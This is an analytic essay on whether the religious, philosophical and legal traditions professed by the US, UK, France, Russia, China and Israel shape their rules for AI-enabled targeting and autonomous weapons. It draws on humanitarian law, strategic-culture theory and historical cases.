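# Whether National Ethical Traditions Shape Military AI Doctrine and Targeting Rules

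## The question, the weapons and the law that applies

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence and propose targets, and some weapons can choose and strike a target without further human action. Governments that buy such systems often publish principles for their use, and often present those principles as expressions of national religious, philosophical or legal values. Those values do not necessarily shape the rules, since a state could write the same rules because it distrusts its own software, or copy them from an ally.

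In July 2023 Lieutenant General Richard Moore, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for plans and programs, made the claim about values unusually bluntly at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. "Our society is a Judeo-Christian society and we have a moral compass," he said, according to Defense One's *Pentagon AI more ethical than adversaries’ because of ‘Judeo-Christian society’* (2023). He added, without naming any country, that not everybody had one and that some would pursue their ends by any means. Defense One pointed out that Russia's leaders were then justifying their invasion of Ukraine as a defence of Christian society.

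Alex John London, who teaches ethics and computational technologies at Carnegie Mellon University, responded in a Washington Post story. "The concerns reflected in AI ethics are broader than any single tradition," he said, and much of the work on them has no tie to religion. Moore then qualified his remark by email, writing that the Air Force would not act on information from AI unless it could ensure that the information was consistent with American values. That "may not be unique to our society", he wrote, but he did not expect it of any potential adversary.

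The emailed version is weaker than the one he gave on stage, and easier to check because it concerns what forces will and won't do. Even if London is right that the worries are widely shared, Moore could still be right that only some armed forces act on them.

The question is whether the ethical tradition a state professes predicts what its forces may not do with AI. An ethical tradition here means a lasting body of religious, philosophical or professional teaching about right conduct in war that a state or its armed forces claims as its own. The test has to be a constraint, meaning a rule that makes a force give up something it could do and would otherwise find useful. A state's promise never to build a weapon that nobody can build is poor evidence of its ethics, because the state gives up nothing by making it.

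Even a real constraint can have several causes. Mark Metcalf, a retired US naval officer who lectures at the University of Virginia, told the same newspaper that China's armed forces want to use AI without weakening the Communist Party's hold over them. The party may lose control of a weapon if an algorithm controls it. A Chinese rule that keeps a person in charge could therefore come from moral teaching or from the party's wish to stay in command, and its wording might be the same in either case.

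The United States, China, Russia, Israel, the United Kingdom and France make a useful comparison because their traditions do not correspond neatly to their circumstances. American, British and French forces belong to one alliance but draw on different religious and legal histories. Russia's leaders appeal to Christianity, as Moore did, and face the alliance as an adversary. China's officials cite Marxism-Leninism. The documents can also be compared with conduct. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites reports that Israel in Gaza and the belligerents in Ukraine have used AI to support decisions in war.

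### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, describes how this works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure features of the surroundings such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon compares these measurements with a stored "target profile", a general description of a type of target, and strikes if they match.

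A warship's close-in gun is a familiar example. Once the crew switches it on, it can detect an incoming missile and fire at it within seconds, usually while an operator watches and can stop the gun. The crew has decided that the gun may fire at missiles, but not which missile or when.

That mechanism doesn't require AI. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that weapons of this general kind have existed for decades. AI could make longer and more open-ended missions possible. According to the ICRC, armed forces have so far mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and under live supervision, but these limits are loosening.

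A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or attack options for a person to approve or reject. The best-known example, Israel's Habsora ("Gospel"), reportedly combines intelligence from many sources to recommend targets, and a human officer authorises each strike.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems go wrong in different ways. If the software mistakes a farm vehicle for an armoured one, an autonomous weapon will attack the vehicle unless something stops it, while a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the mistake and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun give two reasons to doubt that safeguard. People tend to trust an automated output over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias, and fast systems leave little time to check. If an officer approves everything the system recommends, it becomes in effect an autonomous weapon.

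The same equipment can also fall on either side of the line, depending on its mode. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has found, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. For this reason officials often describe the human's role instead of the machine. In American usage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a person "in the loop" selects the targets, a person "on the loop" can monitor and halt the weapon, and with the person "out of the loop" the weapon selects and engages targets by itself. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) treats autonomy as a spectrum across a weapon's functions, so a missile might steer itself while a pilot chooses the target.

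States word their definitions of autonomous weapon systems differently, but in 2026 government experts meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, agreed on a description of lethal ones (Lundgren and Wood, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

### The steps of a strike

Planning for most strikes begins long before anyone sees a target. Commanders set the campaign's goals, and their staffs then list targets and match weapons to them. Blanchard and Bruun judge that AI does little yet to set the goals. It is reportedly already used in listing targets, where software can nominate a person because his pattern of movements and contacts resembles that of people already under suspicion. One American company has advertised a chatbot that helps planners choose a munition.

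Lundgren and Wood use the usual six-step breakdown of a strike: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

- **Find.** A drone or satellite picks up something that might be the launcher. Image-recognition software can search far more footage than analysts can watch, and flag the likely frames.
- **Fix.** Analysts establish where the object is and what it is. Software can compare the image with other evidence, such as intercepted radio signals.
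- **Track.** The truck moves, and someone has to keep hold of it. AI can follow it from one camera to the next. Against people, Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place.
- **Target.** A commander decides whether to attack and with what. Software can rank the options and estimate the damage to nearby buildings. Most of the legal judgement belongs here.
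- **Engage.** A crew fires. A missile that merely homes in on the truck a person has picked is not an autonomous weapon on the ICRC's definition, since the person made the selection.
- **Assess.** Analysts compare images from before and after to see whether the launcher is out of action and who else was hurt. Software can speed up the comparison, and the result feeds the decision to strike again.

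With an autonomous weapon, people make their decisions before the search begins. Engineers write the target profile, and the commander chooses the area and hours of the search. If the commander then sends a loitering munition (a drone that circles an area and then dives onto a target) to hunt for launchers on its own, no one makes a new decision before it strikes a particular truck.

Militaries can use decision-support software in nearly all of the six steps without changing the steps themselves. This makes a simple promise of human control hard to evaluate, because a commander may approve the attack in person but see only the trucks that an algorithm picked out, in the order it ranked them.

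### Where a state writes its rules

A tradition could influence doctrine, rules of engagement and weapons reviews, some of which govern the use of force more directly than others. Doctrine is the official teaching on how armed forces should fight. The US Air Force and NATO both publish targeting doctrine, which is deliberately general. Rules of engagement are orders on when, against whom and with whose approval force may be used. Commanders issue them for a particular operation, can make them stricter than the law, and usually keep them secret. A weapons review is a state's legal examination of a new weapon before it acquires or uses it.

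Published doctrine is the easiest of these to read but the weakest evidence, because praise for restraint in a manual need not oblige anyone to hold fire. A rule of engagement that requires a pilot to return without dropping his bombs is much better evidence, but outsiders seldom see such rules.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, the body of treaties and customs that governs conduct in war, has no general treaty on AI, but it still applies to AI, and people bear the duties it imposes. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC stressed that the humans who use a system must comply with the law, since the system cannot. Three rules govern most decisions to attack, and their fullest treaty text is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I.

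Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Some objects, such as warships, are military by nature. A house or a bridge becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, and can lose that status within an hour. Similarly, a fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian is a lawful target only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A stored profile of a warship goes out of date slowly, but the ICRC thinks it is difficult, if not impossible, to write a profile of human beings that stays accurate between a weapon's activation and its strike.

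The proportionality rule permits an attack on a lawful target even if it may kill civilians, but forbids it if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The protocol gives no numerical threshold and no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, so two honest commanders can disagree about the same strike. This leaves more room for national values, and for expediency, than any other part of the law of targeting.

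Precautions in attack are the practical duties that come with the other two rules. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Much depends on what counts as "feasible". Australia and Austria, among others, declared on joining the protocol that a commander's decision must be judged on the information available at the time. It is not obvious how much checking the duty demands when that information is a score from a program the commander cannot inspect.

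Autonomous weapons make all three rules harder to apply because the legal judgement has to come before activation. In the ICRC's reading, a commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make while active, anywhere in its area, would be lawful. The ICRC concludes that commanders can make this judgement only if the weapon's targets, area and duration are tightly limited. It also wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which goes beyond what many governments accept as existing law.

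### Who has joined Additional Protocol I

The protocol matters for targeting because it put rules on how armies fight into the same treaty as rules protecting people outside the fighting. The ILA American Branch (2016), the US arm of the International Law Association, ranks this among the protocol's most important developments. Four of the six states are parties. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, China joined in 1983, Russia (then the Soviet Union) in 1989, the United Kingdom in 1998 and France in 2001. The United States signed in December 1977 but never ratified, and Israel never signed.

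The three rules also bind the two outsiders through customary law, meaning practice that states follow because they regard it as binding. The ICRC lists distinction, proportionality and precautions among its customary rules. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the main American objection was to Article 1(4), which treats certain wars of national liberation as international conflicts, rather than to these three rules.

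Membership still matters in practice. A party has accepted a written text that its own lawyers and its critics can cite against it, whereas a state outside the treaty can dispute how far custom reaches. The difference is clearest for weapons reviews, which Article 36 obliges parties to conduct for every new weapon. Whether custom imposes the same duty on all states is disputed. Allies in the same operation can also be bound by different treaties, as British and American crews are.

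The protocol's membership gives little support to Moore's version of the claim. The country he was praising signed the protocol but did not ratify it, as did Iran, while China and Russia are parties. But joining is weak evidence of restraint. Russia withdrew its recognition of the protocol's fact-finding commission in 2019, and it was still a party when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

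## How an effect of ethical tradition on doctrine could be shown

The claim that a state's ethical tradition restrains its use of military AI contains four smaller claims, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. The traditions that states profess teach different things about some choice that military AI raises.
2. Officials carry those differences into national policy.
3. The policy changes which weapons reviewers approve and what targeting rules allow.
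4. Commanders keep to those rules in war, even when breaking them would help.

An effect of ethical tradition on targeting depends on four claims, and any of them could be false. Two traditions may forbid the same killings for different reasons, so the difference between them never affects a target list. A ministry may copy an ally's policy and add a preamble about national values. Reviewers applying a policy that requires "appropriate" human control may approve every weapon they would have approved without it. A commander who is losing may ask for a looser rule and get it. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%.

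Teachers of strategy have worried about these gaps for some time. The *Comparative Strategic Cultures Curriculum* (2006), a course prepared for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, has students consider how values become policy and whether the policy a state aspires to can differ much from the one it carries out. The suggested cases are China, the United States, Russia and Israel.

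A tradition could also affect how a military fights without being written into any document. A pilot, for example, may refuse a strike that his orders permit because of how he was raised. Autonomous weapons leave less room for this, since no soldier is present to refuse at the moment of the strike, but the engineers and commanders who set the weapons' limits could still act on their beliefs.

### Strategic culture and the quarrel over testing it

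Since the 1970s, researchers have argued about how to tell whether a nation's strategic culture, meaning its shared beliefs and habits about the use of force, affects the way it fights. An ethical tradition can contribute to strategic culture, as can geography and the memory of past wars.

The term "strategic culture" goes back to Snyder's *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977), a RAND Corporation study prompted by a question about restraint in targeting. American strategists had developed doctrines of limited nuclear war, in which both sides would spare some targets and hold back some weapons even after fighting had started. Snyder argued that these ideas conflicted with deep Soviet beliefs, so Soviet leaders might not return the restraint. He also cautioned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs could change slowly as technology changed, and that Soviet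 leaders might give in to the temptations of a crisis regardless of their doctrine.

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, criticized early work on strategic culture for defining the concept to include both thought and action. If the definition of Russian strategic culture includes how Russia fights, every possible Russian campaign would confirm the theory.

Johnston wanted to separate beliefs from behaviour and then test whether the beliefs predicted the behaviour. His lecture slides, *Caveat Emptor* (2023), describe the method. A strategic culture consists of answers to a few basic questions: how common conflict is in human affairs, whether one side's gain is always the other's loss, and how well violence works. An analyst can find the answers in the metaphors, historical analogies and proverbs that officials take for granted. The answers imply a ranking of options, which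 the analyst can compare with what the state chose. Johnston warns analysts not to credit culture, or any other single cause, with a result until they have compared it with rival causes.

His best-known test was of Ming dynasty China, where he found two traditions side by side. Officials publicly espoused a Confucian tradition that prized virtue over force, but their decisions followed a harder one that he called "parabellum", after the Latin saying that if you want peace, you should prepare for war.

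Colin Gray, one of the early writers whom Johnston criticised, rejected the separation. In *Strategic culture as context* (1999) he argued that people cannot step outside their culture to act, so no behaviour is left for a non-cultural theory to explain. Germans, he argued, fight as Germans even in a war they would never have chosen. In the First World War, Britain, a maritime power, raised a huge army to fight on the continent. Gray thought culture explained why the British found that role so alien, but not why they took it on. In his view, strategic culture "offers context, not reliable causality", and scholars should use it to interpret what a state does instead of predicting it.

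This advice does not help establish whether a tradition forbids anything, because on Gray's account a strict rule and a permissive one would both be cultural, though it may well help an intelligence analyst interpret a Chinese policy paper. Gray also made concessions that his theory does not easily allow. He accepted that early scholars had neglected the friction between what a culture prefers and what a state does, and that an adverse strategic necessity can "subvert or utterly overthrow" a culture's influence. If necessity can overthrow that influence, the influence can be tested against something other than culture.

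Poore (2003), in *What is the context?*, found a similar inconsistency in Gray's work. Gray had written that leaders who decide in haste fall back on "cultural instinct", which implies that people act more culturally at some times than at others. Poore also criticized Johnston, who has to state a tradition's essence before he can test it. Poore thought this was close to the national stereotyping that Johnston accused Gray of, and he doubted that anyone could measure such an essence. He concluded that the search for causes was futile and that Gray's approach, made consistent, was better.

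Poore's worry about measurement is fair for culture at large but weaker for ethical traditions, because armed forces and religious authorities write down much of their teaching. A researcher can read a code of conduct and list what it forbids before looking at the targeting rules. Asking whether a tradition predicts a constraint means siding with Johnston on method, since the question makes sense only if the two are separate things. Johnston and his opponent, Colin Gray, were closer on substance. In his reply to Gray, *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), Johnston wrote that both of them regarded strategic cultures as critical explanations of how groups think and act about force. The dispute over definitions continues. A 2023 review by the research firm NSI still counts "patterned behaviors" as part of strategic culture.

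### What Farrell and Payne expect of military AI

Theo Farrell and Kenneth Payne, who both study war and strategy, applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, a chapter of Kartchner, Bowen and Johnson's *Routledge handbook of strategic culture* (2024). They expect culture to shape military AI through organisations, nations and international society, and they see early signs of difference between the United States, Russia and China. They think groups of states and scientists may over time come to share an understanding of what is appropriate and effective, and that this understanding may eventually become international.

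This expectation is hard to disprove because differences between national rules can be attributed to national culture, and growing similarity to international culture. To test it, researchers have to specify beforehand which influence should prevail on which rule.

Payne was more definite in *The British way in AI warfare* (2021), an essay on the British military website Wavell Room. He wrote that British military AI will "for sure" look very different from China's, because of society's ethics and the forces' habits, such as mission command, in which commanders set a goal and subordinates choose how to reach it. He sounded less sure two months later, when Kaspersen and Payne (2021) discussed the work with Farrell on a Carnegie Council podcast. He said that culture was "really slippery", that outsiders easily fall into stereotypes, and that secrecy makes it hard to judge culture's effect on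 AI with confidence. He then contrasted the United States and China mostly on invention, saying that American individualism and venture capital help researchers create new systems, while China's government has abundant data and practice in using AI for social control. Those may be real cultural differences, but neither makes a force give up something useful.

Mission command can support opposite predictions about how much officers will delegate to software. Officers used to trusting a subordinate's judgement might refuse to extend that trust to software, which has no judgement they can read. Or they might find delegation natural and delegate more to it. Payne likened the use of autonomous systems to "an electronic form" of mission command. Unless the theorist chooses one prediction before looking at British rules, either result will seem to confirm that British culture matters.

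### Rival explanations

Johnson (2006) writes in *Strategic Culture* that most advocates of strategic culture treat it as a supplement to other theories, especially realism, the view that states pursue power and security because nobody else will protect them. Evidence that threat matters therefore doesn't refute a claim about tradition, but the tradition has to explain something that the other theories don't.

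| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical tradition | States with different teachings adopt different limits, and keep them at a cost | States with unlike teachings adopt the same limits, or a state drops its limit as soon as it becomes costly |
| Threat and capability | Rules loosen as danger grows or software improves; states oppose weapons they cannot build | A state under attack keeps a limit on a weapon that it has and that works |
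| Imitation of successful forces | Rules follow those of an ally or admired force, after a delay and often in similar words | A state rejects a practice that its usual model has used with success |
| Law and bureaucracy | Rules track treaty duties and the habits of legal and procurement offices | States with the same duties and similar offices write different limits |
| Regime type | Elected governments resemble one another, as do authoritarian ones | Democracies differ from one another as much as they differ from autocracies |
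| The government of the day | Rules change soon after ministers do | Rules survive a change to a government that had opposed them |

In Payne's account of the threat explanation, each state fears what its rival may be acquiring and invests in response, which leads the rival to do the same. He doubts that an arms-control agreement could stop this, because a state might be able to make a human-controlled system autonomous with only a software upload, which outsiders would struggle to notice. States that face similar dangers can also differ because their capabilities differ. *Artificial Intelligence and Modern Warfare* (2025) compares the United States, China, Russia, India and Ukraine, and attributes differences in their military use of AI to their systems of innovation.

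Law is the hardest of these to separate from tradition, since an ethical tradition can include the professional teaching of military lawyers. One way to separate them is to compare national rules with what the law already requires. Britain and France are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so the protocol cannot explain a difference between their rules, but a national rule that goes further than the protocol might reflect a national tradition.

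Two explanations that predict the same rule may still predict different details. If a Chinese rule that keeps a person in charge came from the party's worry about losing control, which Metcalf described, it would likely reserve important decisions for senior and politically reliable officers. If the rule came from moral teaching, it would likely require that the person, whatever their rank, have enough time and information to judge the strike and refuse it.

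### What six cases can show

Suppose someone uses ethical traditions to predict which three of the six states researchers will classify as having strict rules and which three as having permissive ones. There are 20 ways to choose three states out of six, so if tradition had no effect and every split were equally likely, the prediction would be entirely correct by luck one time in 20. Even a perfect prediction would therefore only just meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

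A single wrong prediction would make the result useless as evidence. If one state predicted to be strict turns out permissive, then one predicted to be permissive must be strict, and a random split would match the predictions at least that well in 10 of the 20 possible cases.

Ranking the states from strictest to most permissive uses more information, but the hurdle is still high. The standard measure, Spearman's rank correlation, runs from 1, when the actual order matches the predicted one, to −1, when it is exactly reversed. For six states it equals

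1 − (sum of *d*²) ÷ 35

where *d* is the gap between a state's predicted and actual rank. Six states can stand in 720 different orders. Only 12 of these give a correlation of 0.89 or more and another 12 give −0.89 or less, so luck produces a result this strong, in one direction or the other, 3.3% of the time. The next value down, 0.83, has a chance of 5.8% and fails the test. To pass, at most two separate pairs of neighbours in the predicted order may have changed places.

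Even these figures overstate the strength of the comparison. The table contains six explanations, and if each predicted a different split into three and three, there would be a 30% chance that one of them matched the cases perfectly by luck. The cases also aren't independent. If Britain and France took a rule from the United States, those three states are closer to one case than three. If those three turned out to have strict rules and China, Russia and Israel permissive ones, imitation within an alliance would explain the pattern as well as Western Christianity or liberalism would, because the strict states would also be the three NATO members.

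Johnston counts several competing strategic cultures in China alone, from a Maoist belief in struggle to a liberal faith in trade and institutions, so an analyst who picks the relevant tradition after reading the rules can find one to match any result. He also warns of "maximum difference imaging", the habit of exaggerating how much a rival differs from oneself, and suggests describing a country's present decision-makers by the type of beliefs they hold rather than by nationality.

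A failed prediction would be weak evidence against an effect of tradition. Even if tradition decided each state's rule three times out of four, independently of the other states, all six would follow their traditions only about 18% of the time. Six cases can still refute universal claims, because a single state that professes a tradition but lacks a certain constraint disproves the claim that the tradition always produces that constraint.

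### Changes within one state, and how a rule was drafted

A change inside one state is more informative because so much else stays the same. If a government loosens a targeting rule a month after an attack, its religion and legal training haven't changed, so they can't explain the new rule. This fits Gray's view that anything people could reshape from one decade to the next hardly deserved to be called culture. A tradition might still explain how far the government loosened the rule, or why some other limit didn't change. The best cases to study are those in which military advantage and the tradition favor opposite choices.

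According to Kartchner, in *Strategic Culture and WMD Decision Making*, Iran's leaders were at first inclined to forgo chemical weapons in their 1980s war with Iraq because the Prophet Muhammad had prohibited the use of poison. Iraq then inflicted horrific losses on Iran with chemical attacks, and other governments did little about it. Ayatollah Khomeini reversed the policy after intense debates with the military and the clergy. A researcher who compared Iran with other states before the attacks would have concluded that its tradition predicted restraint, but the same comparison after the reversal would have led to the opposite conclusion. Following Iran through the war suggests that the prohibition mattered until keeping it became more dangerous.

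Anthony Cain, whose US Air War College paper Kartchner quotes, reads the reversal as a basically secular decision about military effectiveness that needed justification under Islamic law to become legitimate. Even on that reading, the tradition may have had an effect if Iran went without the weapons during the time it took to win over the clergy. That effect would be smaller than the one a government claims when it says its faith forbids a weapon.

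Comparing two states in similar circumstances is a weaker version of this test. Kartchner also reports a comparison of Ukraine and Belarus, which both had nuclear weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up. Glenn Chafetz, Hillel Abramson and Suzette Grillot attributed Ukraine's greater reluctance to give them up partly to culture, because Ukraine saw itself as a great power and Belarus was more disposed to accommodate others. But both states gave up the weapons, and Ukraine's reluctance could also be explained by the fact that it arguably had more to fear from Russia.

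Different causes can lead to the same text, and records of how officials drafted a rule can show which cause produced it. The strongest evidence for tradition would be minutes and drafts showing that commanders asked for an option, a chaplain or lawyer objected on grounds recognisably drawn from the tradition, and the next draft omitted the option. Paragraphs copied from an ally's manual would point to imitation, and repeated test reports of misidentified vehicles would point to doubts about the software. If the passage on national values first appears in the final draft, after officials have settled the rule, it probably did not influence the rule.

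Such records are limited as evidence because officials write minutes knowing that others may read them, and governments can keep them closed for decades. Values may also have been present even if the records don't mention them. Johnston treats what people consistently leave unsaid as possible evidence of culture, because people don't argue for what everyone present takes for granted. That is reasonable, but if an analyst counts both mention and silence as support, the theory again becomes impossible to refute.

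### Values as cover, and rules nobody outside can read

Some researchers in the 1980s thought that leaders used strategic culture mainly to make violence against their enemies look legitimate. In Johnston's summary of this work, culture justified strategic choices but didn't explain them. Moore's remarks at the Hudson Institute would fit that view. Kartchner argues instead that analysts who dismiss cultural language as propaganda lose a guide to motives.

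Both could be right about different statements. If a government announces that its values require a person to approve every strike, judges, opponents and its own soldiers can hold it to that, even if the announcement was cynical. They would have nothing specific to hold it to if it had announced only that it has values. And if officials can invoke the same tradition for a rule and then for its reversal, as Iran's leaders did, the tradition alone did not determine the rule.

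Secrecy is a harder problem because it affects which evidence is available. If all six states had the same permissive rules of engagement, but only three also published a strict-sounding policy, a researcher who relied on public documents and treated silence as permission would find three strict states and three permissive ones. The difference would reflect only which states publish their policies, and regime type might explain that quite well.

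Hidden rules can be looser or stricter than published ones, because governments have reason to hide both rules that would embarrass them and strict rules that an enemy could exploit, for example by parking launchers beside schools. Outsiders also learn more about forces that are fighting than about forces at peace, through leaks, wreckage and survivors' accounts. A researcher can avoid guessing by recording a secret rule as unknown. But if that removes three of the six states, the remaining three will match any predicted order by chance one time in six.

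## The ethical traditions the six states claim

American, British and French ideas of a just war descend from much the same teaching. Christian writers, notably Augustine in the fifth century and Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth, worked out when a ruler may go to war and what soldiers may do in it.

The part of that teaching most relevant to targeting is the doctrine of double effect. As the editors of The New York Review of Books summarise it, an attacker who strikes a military target is not to blame for civilian deaths he foresees, provided he does not intend them and they are not out of proportion to the target's military value. The American philosopher Michael Walzer thought this standard too lenient. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he added that attackers must positively intend that civilians not die, and must take steps to save them even at some risk to themselves. The later Israeli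 argument centred on how much risk attackers must accept.

### American, British and French versions of just war

Walzer told Haaretz (2026) that only Catholic universities taught just war theory when he began his book, and that he set out to write a secular version. The US Military Academy at West Point made it required reading within months of publication, and officers later told him they had carried it to Iraq. Lazar (2017) also credits the book with influencing public policy and military education. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* describes the just war tradition as part of the philosophical foundation of the modern law of war.

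The other American strand is legalism, the habit of settling moral questions about war by writing rules and consulting lawyers. Its founding text is the code that the jurist Francis Lieber wrote for the Union Army in 1863, under which soldiers at war remain "moral beings, responsible to one another and to God". But Just Security's *Israel’s Rewriting of the Law of War* points out that Lieber also believed some wars were vital to the progress of civilised nations, and that he permitted massive harm to civilians to win them quickly. An officer could therefore fairly quote Lieber either to support using software to speed up targeting or to argue for slowing it down.

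Legalism gives no particular reason to refuse an autonomous weapon. The same Pentagon manual treats distinction and proportionality as duties of people, not weapons, and allows that autonomy may help people carry them out. The five AI principles that the Defense Department adopted in 2020 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) contain none of the Judeo-Christian language that General Moore later used to explain American restraint.

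British forces tend to put their ethics in professional terms. British doctrine places ethics in the "moral component" of fighting power, which it defines as the ability to get people to fight. Under its "service test", the British Army judges misconduct by whether a soldier's behaviour has harmed or is likely to harm the Army's effectiveness. This ties good conduct to winning, which may be why it works as a code for soldiers, but it offers little reason to give up a machine that helps them win. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note on unmanned aircraft went further, raising the worry that leaders would find force more attractive once it no longer put their own people at risk.

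Britain has its own history of disagreement over bombing. In February 1944 George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, told the House of Lords that the military targets inside German cities could not justify bombing the whole of each city. He was applying ordinary just war teaching. The government also believed it was fighting a just war, but it rejected his argument, and the Royal Air Force bombed Dresden a year later.

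French official language is secular because the Republic separated church and state in 1905. Under the French Army's code, soldiers should control their use of force, respect the adversary and take care to spare civilians. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons, partly because it considered them contrary to the French soldier's commitments to honour, dignity and humanity. But it accepted research on partly autonomous weapons. Catholic teaching reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

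Neither the republican nor the Catholic tradition led French officers to agree about torture in Algeria. In 1957 General Jacques Pâris de Bollardière, a devout Catholic, asked to be relieved of his command because he would not accept torture, and the army confined him to a fortress for 60 days. That same year Father Louis Delarue, chaplain to the parachute division fighting in Algiers, wrote a defence of harsh interrogation as the lesser evil.

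Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, compared how the United States and its allies approached the ethics of military AI, excluding autonomous weapons. She found more agreement than difference, with all of them stressing existing law and the central role of humans. The few differences came mainly from the civilian ideas about accountability and trust that each ally had borrowed. A shared just war tradition could explain this pattern, but imitation could explain it equally well, since many allies were consciously copying the American principles or setting themselves apart from them.

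### Russia's church and its Soviet inheritance

The Russian Orthodox Church set out its teaching on war in *The Basis of the Social Concept*, which its bishops adopted in 2000. The document treats war as evil but permits it in defence of one's neighbours and to restore justice. Its conditions for a just war come openly from the Western tradition of Augustine. They include proportionate losses and the protection of civilians from direct attack, which puts the Church's stated position on targeting close to what West Point teaches.

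Patriarch Kirill, the head of the church, has since been more permissive. In September 2022, days after President Putin ordered a partial mobilisation, he said that a soldier who dies doing his duty in Ukraine washes away all his sins. In March 2024 a council he chairs called the invasion a "holy war". A holy war can still have rules, but neither statement adds to those the 2000 document sets for soldiers.

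The Soviet tradition in Russia's armed forces is older than their present alliance with the church. Marxist-Leninist teaching judged wars just or unjust by who was fighting and which class interests they served. It also valued central direction. In 2018, Russia brought back a military-political directorate, a descendant of the Soviet body that supervised soldiers' beliefs.

Russia's 2014 Military Doctrine presents tradition as something to protect, listing attempts to undermine its historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions among the dangers to the country. The armed forces' 2001 manual on humanitarian law is based on treaties rather than tradition. Neither gives a religious reason for withholding fire, and there is little evidence that Orthodox teaching limits Russian weapons.

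### China's classics and the Party's army

Classical Chinese writing on war contains detailed restraints, some of them stricter than modern law. *The Methods of the Sima*, a military text from about the fourth century BC, tells an invading army to send the old and the young home unharmed, to leave alone grown men who do not fight, and to treat the enemy's wounded and return them. Mencius, the Confucian philosopher of the same period, set a stricter standard for going to war, judging that the chronicle of the preceding age recorded no righteous wars, only some better than others.

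Other Chinese writers have mocked such scruples. In 638 BC Duke Xiang of Song refused to attack an enemy army while it was crossing a river, waited until it had formed up, and lost the battle. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that his forces were not Duke Xiang and had no use for his "asinine ethics". Mao did impose rules of conduct, including bans on stealing from peasants and mistreating prisoners, but he defended them largely as a way to win popular support.

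China's 2019 defence white paper invokes the gentler tradition. It attributes the defensive nature of China's defence policy partly to a culture that treats peace and harmony as fundamental. This claim concerns when China fights and places no limit on whom a Chinese drone may strike. Johnston's study of the Ming also gives reason to be cautious about inferring policy from such passages.

In practice, the Communist Party teaches Chinese soldiers, and it has held since Mao's time that it must command the armed forces. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design III* (Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that Chinese discussion of military AI ethics stresses sovereignty and the primacy of the Party, and that Party committees inside the state arms companies shape the companies' priorities. Mako thinks such a centralised system could in theory impose the same legal standards on every weapon, but finds that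 the drive for speed usually prevails.

In March 2026 a Chinese state company demonstrated a swarm in which one operator directed up to 96 drones, with software that the company said could identify and strike targets by itself. Such a system may satisfy a Party worried about obedience, but it would not obviously meet the expectation in *The Methods of the Sima* that soldiers notice which men are not fighting.

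### Israel's "purity of arms" and Jewish law

During the Arab revolt of 1936–39 against British rule in Palestine, Zionist thinkers such as Berl Katznelson developed a standard they called "purity of arms". The Algemeiner's *Purity of Arms* calls the phrase a religious neologism and describes Katznelson's aim as loyalty to both historic Jewish values and universal ethics. Purity of arms is now one of the values in the ethical code of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). The Jewish Virtual Library lists four sources for the code: the IDF's own heritage, Israel's democratic institutions and laws, the tradition of the Jewish people, and universal moral values. Every recruit studies the code in basic training.

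Asa Kasher, the Tel Aviv University philosopher who drafted the IDF's code in the 1990s, has written for JCFA, an Israeli research institute, that two of its values are rooted in Jewish traditions of self-restraint and the sanctity of life. The English version on the IDF's *Our Mission* page mentions no Jewish source. Under "Purity of Arms", soldiers do "everything in their power to prevent harm" to uninvolved civilians, and under "Human Life", they risk themselves and their comrades "only to the extent required to fulfill their mission". A soldier choosing between walking up to a house to make sure it is empty and shelling it from a distance will find support for either choice.

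My Jewish Learning's *The Ethics of Jewish War* calls the Jewish tradition on conduct in battle "rather thin" because Jews had no army for most of their history. Once Israel was founded and at war, rabbis had to work quickly. In October 1953, after infiltrators from Jordan killed a mother and two of her children with a grenade, Israeli forces raided the village of Qibya and killed about sixty people, including women and children. Klapper's *Civilian Casualties in the Light of Halakhah and Ethics* revisits a 1954 article in which Rabbi Shaul Yisraeli concluded that Jewish law could justify the raid. He argued in part that Jewish law accepts war because nations accept it among themselves. This reasoning makes the tradition's limits depend on what other states do.

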